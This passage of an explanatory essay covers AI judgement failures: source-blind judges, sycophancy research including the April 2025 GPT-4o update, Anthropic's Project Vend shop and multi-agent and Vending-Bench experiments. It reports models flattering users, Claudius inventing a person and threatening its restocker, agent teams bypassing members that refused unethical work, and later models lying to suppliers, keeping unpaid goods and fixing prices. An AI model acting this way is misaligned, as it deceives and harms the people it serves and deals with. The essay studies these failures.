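Giving the judge the source did not always help much. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%, which suggests that the judge could not make good use of so much text. On translations out of English, it found fewer errors when it could see the original. Missing information is therefore the main problem for errors that only the source can reveal, but supplying the source does not guarantee a good verdict.

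### Why feedback can be worse than none

Kumar and colleagues next had models revise their work after reading a judge's report. In the largest test, two small open models wrote 1,080 responses to requests with 1,664 checkable requirements, such as a length or a keyword. The models could see the request while revising, but in one condition the judge had seen only the response. A program then counted how many requirements the revised responses met. Smaller tests covered question answering and arithmetic.

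| | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report from an automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first test, feedback from the judge without the request led the models to fix 90 failed requirements and break 331 they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the rest broke as side effects of changes elsewhere.

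As with self-correction, if a response already meets 84% of its requirements, a revision improves it only by fixing unmet requirements at more than five times the rate at which it breaks met ones. The judge's feedback led the models to fix about a third of the unmet requirements and break about a quarter of the met ones. Over three rounds on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

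Few people would deploy a judge that cannot see the request at all. A more realistic follow-up on the same 300 responses showed the judge what the user wanted but not the requirements on format, length and wording, which companies often put in a separate prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, and two repeats gave nearly the same result. But on question answering, feedback from the judge without the source did about as much harm as an instruction to revise with no feedback, so the pressure to change something may have caused most of that harm.

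In arithmetic, the instruction to revise, with no other feedback, led the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. A judge must also be able to use the material it is given. Even with access to the problem, Gemini's feedback slightly lowered the score, while Claude Haiku 4.5's raised it by about 6 points under the same conditions.

The revising models were small, and a stronger one might reject more false complaints. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before most of the tests, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set. The theory behind the experiments predicted the size of the effects badly, so the findings rest on the measured comparisons rather than the theory.

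The workshop's assistant could run into the same problem. If a judge reads the letter about the hinges without the supplier's email about the flood, it may call the letter too soft, and the assistant may then make a suitable letter worse.

### Guessing a writer's age

Sometimes the missing information is not in any document the user could add. Lee asked six models to match three short answers about happiness to their authors, and the models had only the texts and three descriptions. Lee also asked for the probability of each author. In another version, Lee gave no descriptions and asked for an age, and counted an estimate as correct if it was a range that included 17 or a single figure within three years of 17.

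| | Three texts matched | Three texts, with probabilities | Teenager's text matched | Teenager's age estimated freely | Average confidence when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 99% | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 76% | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 27% | 19% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 34% | 19% | 0% | 86% |
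| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 18% | 10% | 0% | 88% |

Every model did much worse without the descriptions. Matching is easier because a model can rule out two authors without estimating the third one's age well. The same three texts also appeared in every session, so a high score may mean that a model solved one puzzle repeatedly.

When Lee introduced the texts as answers from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them a written survey made no difference. The college setting was true, so in this case accurate context made the judgement worse. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. Declining may have been the best answer. Lee did not test human readers, who might have made the same mistakes.

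After each matching session under three of the conditions, Lee revealed the authors and asked the model to explain its choices. The models blamed the texts or the set-up in only 4 of the 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than the other models did, and it opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The models wrote their explanations after seeing the correct answers, and each session started afresh, so the explanations could not improve the next guess. A model's fluent account of its error is therefore little reason to trust its next judgement.

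### Professional writers and other readers

Even experts often disagree about the quality of writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from earlier studies, including one in which experts applied pass-or-fail tests to short stories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for plot structure, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme. A model judge that agreed with one of these experts at 0.4 on plot would be doing about as well as another expert, but the same score on theme would be poor because the experts agreed with each other much more often there.

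In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing and 131 lay readers compared pairs of excerpts with the same content, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer in style to the original, and no writer judged their own work. The study concludes that AI writing can reach expert level after fine-tuning on high-quality books. If so, better examples can make up for some of what ordinary training leaves out, which supports the training explanation, although the study tested how well models write rather than how well they judge writing.

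Readers agree more when the differences are large. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people scored 30 Korean essays with a rubric of 16 criteria. All three gave each of four models a higher average than the students, by 9 to 31 points, but they disagreed about which model was best. They also agreed less about natural phrasing and creativity than about the total score. A model judge could agree with all three that the models outscored the students and still be unable to settle which of two good essays is better.

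### Passing the tests and passing review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether code needs less judgement because automatic tests can grade it. For its paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix real issues. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

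The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic tests still gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

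Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the issue, so the tests had missed functional failures as well as poor style. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests can also be too strict, because programmers write them to confirm one particular change and not every valid solution. In METR's small check, the tests had rejected a good change for only one of 27 issues.

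The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were unable to write acceptable code. It expects better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. That fits the training explanation, since a model rewarded for passing tests gets no extra reward for code a maintainer would want to keep. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

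### Research that its own reviewers rejected

Research is even harder to grade, and experts often disagree about it. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose reviewers who knew the questions unusually well. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model credits, and had the papers' original authors review the results.

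The authors reviewed both AI-written papers and rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and the conclusions unsupported, although the agents had done all the engineering without help. The sample was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have favoured their own approach. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

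Agreement between model judges would have been a poor substitute for these reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of literature reviews, including aspects on which they matched experts poorly. Both models may have preferred fluent, well-formatted text. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so their judgements reflected more than individual taste.

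But model reviewers did identify what was wrong with the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get AI reviews as they worked, and across dozens of rounds the agents' review process never recommended acceptance. That alone proves little, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed with the researchers, but the AI reviews also raised many of the same faults that the researchers later found. The agents received this criticism while they could still act on it, so missing information does not explain why the papers stayed bad. They added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction, and both runs ended with more than half of the credits unspent.

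## A tone that passed the tests: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in most of the company's tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed something was wrong with the model's manner, but the company gave more weight to the test results. It explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the short post "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

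### What the tests showed and what the testers felt

The update changed GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

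The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

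Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

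OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, in sessions it called "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of these impressions alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

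The vibe checks existed to catch problems that the other tests might miss, so a disagreement between them and the numbers was a reason to investigate. The numbers also provided less independent support than they seemed to, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used an A/B test to measure whether users approved of it. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether approval was the right thing to train on.

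Still, it is easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and always following their instincts might have blocked some of those updates too. The company decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

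### How a little more approval can change the result

Suppose the workshop owner writes a furious letter to her hinge supplier and asks the assistant whether it is fair. A frank reply says that the letter is too harsh. A flattering one says that she has every right to be angry. Suppose also that training combines a measure of quality with a measure of immediate approval:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

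Here w is the weight on approval. If the frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, the frank reply earns more reward as long as w is below one third. One change to training might raise w from 0 to 0.2, and the frank reply would still win. A second change might raise w to 0.4, and the flattering reply would then win by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its weights and these numbers are invented, but they show how two changes that each look harmless can do damage together.

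The owner clicks the thumbs-up within seconds of reading the reply. If the supplier drops her as a customer a week later, nothing connects that loss to her click. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure because the company has to wait for it and many other things affect it in the meantime.

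### Why users liked the worse adviser

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how this kind of support affects people, with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in conflicts taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers used only conflicts in which readers had blamed the writer. Each participant saw a reply that either supported the writer's actions or agreed with the readers. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised them.

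After the live conversations, people who had received support felt about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

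Yet across the experiments, people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the supportive model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. That model would have won an A/B test based on these ratings, even though it made people less willing to apologise. People may therefore have responded well to OpenAI's update partly because of its fault.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies. Warm, informal replies changed participants' views of the conflict no more than neutral replies with the same message, so making a model sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence. Some participants described the supportive models as "objective" or "fair".

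The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones and included no neutral replies, because participants often took those as approval. The difference between the two therefore includes any effect of being criticised. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Those results show that a model can change how people see their own conflicts, but they don't show how often it misleads them.

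### How often models take the user's side

The same study compared 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of the replies that clearly took a side. The models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models still supported the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

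The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for less obvious ways of protecting a user's self-image. For each type of behaviour, they subtracted the share of human replies that showed it from the share of model replies that did. The results for the general advice questions were:

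| | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 22% | 72% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 21% | 84% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 88% |

A model might disagree with people because it has different moral standards, which would not be sycophancy. To tell the two apart, the researchers used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 conflicts from the other party's point of view, choosing conflicts in which forum readers had sided with the writer. A model with unusual standards should still blame one party. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

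Missing information may explain some of this. A model read only one party's account at a time, and a person who heard each side separately might also be too generous to both. But models that read the same accounts differed widely, which suggests that missing information is not the whole explanation.

GPT-4o cleared both parties in 40% of the conflicts. The researchers used a version from November 2024, so the model already had this tendency before the failed update.

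### Where in training the tendency appears

The *ELEPHANT* study also examined datasets of paired answers that developers use for preference training. On advice questions, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers also avoided direct guidance slightly more often. These gaps are small, but many small preferences in the same direction can add up during training.

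*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data can't solve the problem, because people who pick the better of two answers cannot separate quality from agreement. An experiment in *ELEPHANT* gives some reason to doubt this. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs in which the preferred answer validated the user only if the human reply to the same request had done so. On new advice questions, the model's rate of validation fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Training on preferences can therefore teach restraint if the preferred answers show it. However, the researchers labelled the preferred answers by rule. Raters asked which answers they liked might still have favoured agreement.

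The same method failed to stop the model from accepting doubtful assumptions. The model can answer "I believe he was my soulmate" with less sympathy mainly by changing its tone. Questioning the assumption requires it to identify the assumption and judge whether it is worth raising, which may take more ability or more facts about the person.

Most sycophancy may not begin with preference training, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. On the *ELEPHANT* questions, OLMo 3 had an average sycophancy rate of 53% as a base model, 84% after fine-tuning on example answers and 88% after preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised the rate in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

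However, larger models had written many of the example answers after going through preference training themselves, so human preferences may have reached the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their results may not apply to larger models. Their findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, which concerns a new reward signal in a model that already had some tendency to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that when preference training does increase sycophancy, researchers often cannot tell whether the reward model, the training algorithm or their combination is responsible.

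### Models that outscore people on social tests

Models often do well on tests of social understanding, which we would not expect if they simply did not understand social situations. Psychologists measure one form of this understanding with situational judgement tests, in which people read about a situation, often at work, and choose the best response from a list. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) found that some models beat people at this kind of judgement.

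Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the studies that validated the tests. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes another comparison, in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding irony, hints and false beliefs, but did worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something tactless without realising it.

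These results count against the idea that models lack social knowledge. But the writer of a multiple-choice test has already done much of the judging by noticing that the situation calls for a decision, choosing the relevant facts and including a good response among the options. If the workshop owner had asked only for a spelling check of her furious letter, and not whether it was fair, the assistant would have had to notice that the letter was too harsh and decide whether and how to say so.

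The model also usually isn't talking to the person in a test question, so it has nobody to please. A real user may be upset, repeat the request or ask for a discount for the third time. Tests are scored against an answer key, normally based on what experts or most people think, and no such key exists for a letter to a supplier.

The paired conflicts in *ELEPHANT* show how much the response format can matter. GPT-5 cleared both parties in 22% of the conflicts when it could give only a verdict, but accepted both parties' framing in 81% when it wrote free-form advice. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since accepting someone's framing is less than declaring them innocent. Still, the verdicts alone would not have shown how rarely GPT-5 questioned the story it was given.

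Cheng and colleagues also rewrote requests in the third person, so that users no longer seemed to be asking about themselves. On forum posts in which readers had blamed the writer, this reduced GPT-4o's validation rate from 76 points above the human rate to 32 points above it. As in the self-correction experiments, the model judged much the same content differently depending on whose it appeared to be. It was therefore capable of more restraint than it usually showed when answering users. However, it accepted the framing of the rewritten requests slightly more often than that of the originals.

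### Measuring flattery without punishing kindness

Sycophancy has not disappeared since OpenAI withdrew the update. The company presented GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a less sycophantic model, and the *ELEPHANT* results partly support this. On general advice questions, GPT-5 avoided direct guidance 32 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 78 points for GPT-4o. But when users' statements rested on doubtful assumptions, GPT-5 accepted the assumption 95% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. This was the highest rate of the 11 models.

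All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't measure how current models behave. Reasoning may reduce sycophancy. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's five-week course project, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was less likely to side with both parties to a conflict, though this finding covers only one, older model.

Tests also give conflicting results on which models are sycophantic. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o did badly and Gemini did best, but an earlier study of models that abandon correct answers under pressure found the reverse. A model can keep its correct answer to a sum when a user objects, yet still take the user's side in a quarrel. If a developer reports a low sycophancy score in a system card, the document that describes a model's testing, readers need to know which behaviour was measured.

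*FIGS* (2026) raises a more basic objection to *ELEPHANT*, which counts acknowledging a user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. By that standard, a reply that begins with sympathy and then tells the user she was wrong looks partly sycophantic. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote replies designed to get the lowest possible *ELEPHANT* scores. The replies passed that test and *FIGS*'s own sycophancy check, but most failed the *FIGS* check for whether a reply gives the user an appropriate amount of validation. The *ELEPHANT* scorers also judge each reply separately, so they cannot detect a model that gives an honest answer and then softens it when the user objects.

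Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation is sometimes helpful, and they ran into the same difficulty when they tried to reduce it. Models told to be less validating withheld sympathy even where it was appropriate. When the researchers told them to be less validating only "when it is appropriate", the models could not reliably judge when that was, and tended to apply the instruction to nearly every request or to almost none.

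## Running a shop: Project Vend

The harm is hard to measure when an assistant takes its user's side too readily, but when a shopkeeper gives in to customers, the shop loses money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and failed to make a profit. Anthropic then continued the experiment with newer models and better tools, and other AI-run shops have followed.

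### How the shop worked

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack.

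Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers, and not to let its balance fall below zero, which would mean bankruptcy. Claudius paid for its stock and paid Andon Labs by the hour for any physical work, such as restocking the fridge. Andon Labs also played the wholesalers, though nobody told Claudius this. Anthropic judged the business by its net value over time.

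Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

The customers were unusual in that many of them immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused their requests for harmful substances, and it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk. But no person ran the same shop for comparison, so people can disagree about what a competent manager would have done.

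### Four failures in phase one

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. A competent manager would have seen a possible profit of $85, less delivery and labour, and asked for payment in advance in case the offer was a joke. Claudius could have looked up the price, so missing information is a poor explanation for its decision. Eagerness to please doesn't explain it either, since accepting would have pleased the customer.

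Another employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost and sold cubes for less than it had paid. Buying a large batch caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Before buying so many, a manager would have got a wholesale price, added delivery and labour, and considered how long the craze would last. Claudius started taking pre-orders for special items after a customer suggested it, but pre-orders still lose money if the price is too low.

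Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of its customers. If a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same amount. A manager would have asked whether the discount could attract that many extra sales, which was unlikely because almost every customer already qualified for it.

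Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again, even though it had evidently understood the argument. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, which would make the discounts a form of sycophancy. The company also says that learning and memory were substantial problems, so Claudius may have resumed the discounts because it lost track of its decision, not because it wanted to please customers.

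The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke.

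A manager who learned that Sarah did not exist would have checked the messages before threatening the firm that restocked the fridge, and promised a delivery only if someone could make it. But Claudius mainly failed to keep track of facts, since it was acting on a false belief about what it was. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

### What better tools and procedures changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports much better results. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the original model. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London, though it still could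 not reliably make a profit even on its most popular products.

Anthropic says fixed procedures were among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Better instructions also reduced its unwise discounts. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs.

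Anthropic introduced these changes over several months and did not test them one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. By then, employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have improved the shop's accounts even with the original shopkeeper.

The tools gave Claudius information it had lacked, and the procedure made Claudius use it. If the inventory shows that a cube cost $40, Claudius only has to compare that with the selling price to avoid a loss. But people supplied the judgement behind the rule. They had watched Claudius make the same mistake repeatedly and worked out which check would prevent it. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to go through a human for every purchase.

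The procedures helped less when something new happened. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to agree. Under the draft terms, the engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions directly from a supplier. If the price was above $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it was below, he would pay the shop. At $0.90, for example, the shop would lose $100. The shop would be betting on the price of onions without charging a fee for the risk. The $0.65 was also only the midpoint of one supplier's price range. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the shop dropped the plan.

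Few shop managers would know that law, but a competent one would have asked what the shop could gain from the bet, and probably whether a snack shop was allowed to make it.

Claudius handled other unexpected situations no better. After an employee reported shoplifting, it proposed to message the unidentified thieves and demand payment. It also tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the rate was well below California's minimum wage. Askell and colleagues warn that rules go wrong in unforeseen situations like these.

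### The AI chief executive

Anthropic also tried to supply the missing judgement with another agent, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

These figures make Seymour Cash, the chief executive, look more effective than it was. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic does not publish the total cost, but concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash.

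The supervisor's work was also unreliable. In one message it gave a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20, then stated the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours, until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions.

Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which probably explains much of this. Suppose a shopkeeper and a supervisor would each approve 30% of the bad deals that customers propose. Only 9% of bad deals get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 30% do if the supervisor misses the same ones. The onion contract was a shared mistake, since Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up the terms. A supervisor from another company might not have helped much, because models from three companies mostly made the same mistakes when Kaddour and colleagues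 tested them.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-up in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the shopkeeper and its AI chief executive started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to get things for free, so this tested the AIs' resistance to manipulation more than their everyday shopkeeping.

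### Teams that compromise with their expert

A second agent might still help if it knew something the first did not. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory University and Apple, tested whether teams of models use the knowledge of a member that knows more than the rest. In one exercise, four agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about every item. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted.

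The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's list, so a perfect ranking scored 0. They then compared the team with the expert working alone:

relative gap = (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error

When nobody told the team who the expert was, its error was 79% larger than the expert's. When the researchers identified the expert and urged the others to defer to it, the gap was about the same, at 82%. In a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the gap was 56% when the expert wasn't identified and 59% when it was. In a third, about choosing a student president, identifying the expert narrowed the gap from 99% to 74%, though the uncertainty in these figures is large. The teams did badly even when they knew who the expert was, so their main problem was failing to use its expertise.

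The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one Moon exercise, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points, but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more did worse and teams that deferred more did better. In the third, the pattern was similar but could have been due to chance. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

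Compromise did help when Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the ranking, and the team's result barely suffered. Agreeableness learned in training may explain both effects, but the researchers present this only as a hypothesis because they did not compare trained models with base models.

The ranking exercises used two small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also gave more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in some teams, 100 questions from each of five standard tests:

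| | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert questions | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that did not know who their expert was had losses of up to 41.1% compared with a perfect team, which would always pick the right answer if any member had it. The paper's summary wrongly gives this figure for teams that did know. With the expert named, the loss on the same questions was about 24%, and those teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide which model to name as the expert on each question, which nobody running a real shop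 could do. Without that help, the teams did no better than their best member on any test, and they did much worse on mathematics.

Newer models can be much better at sharing what they know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts favouring the right one. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so splitting the facts between several agents only makes the decision harder if one agent can have them all.

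Giving one agent authority over the others may not solve this. Anthropic also had groups of agents build a computer game. In some groups, it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were bad with or without a chief executive. This is consistent with Seymour Cash's record, though making a good game and refusing a bad discount are very different tasks.

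Teams of agents can also pursue a goal at the expense of ethics. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* describes 12 simulated business tasks in which groups of agents met commercial goals better than single agents did, but made decisions that were less ethical on average. When some agents refused to work on proposals for ethical reasons, the others could stop messaging them and continue. Adding a second agent with better judgement therefore helps little if the first can bypass it.

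### Simulated shops in 2026

Project Vend used models that are now old, and later ones do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It has to find suppliers, some of which try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries, bankrupt suppliers and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances from September:

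| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same series as Grok 4.7, finished with $35. However, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best model's balance, though no person is known to have done it. Running the model for a simulated year also costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Subtracting these costs would cut GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,100 to about $400.

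The leading models no longer give everything away, but some have gone to the other extreme. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. When several models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games.

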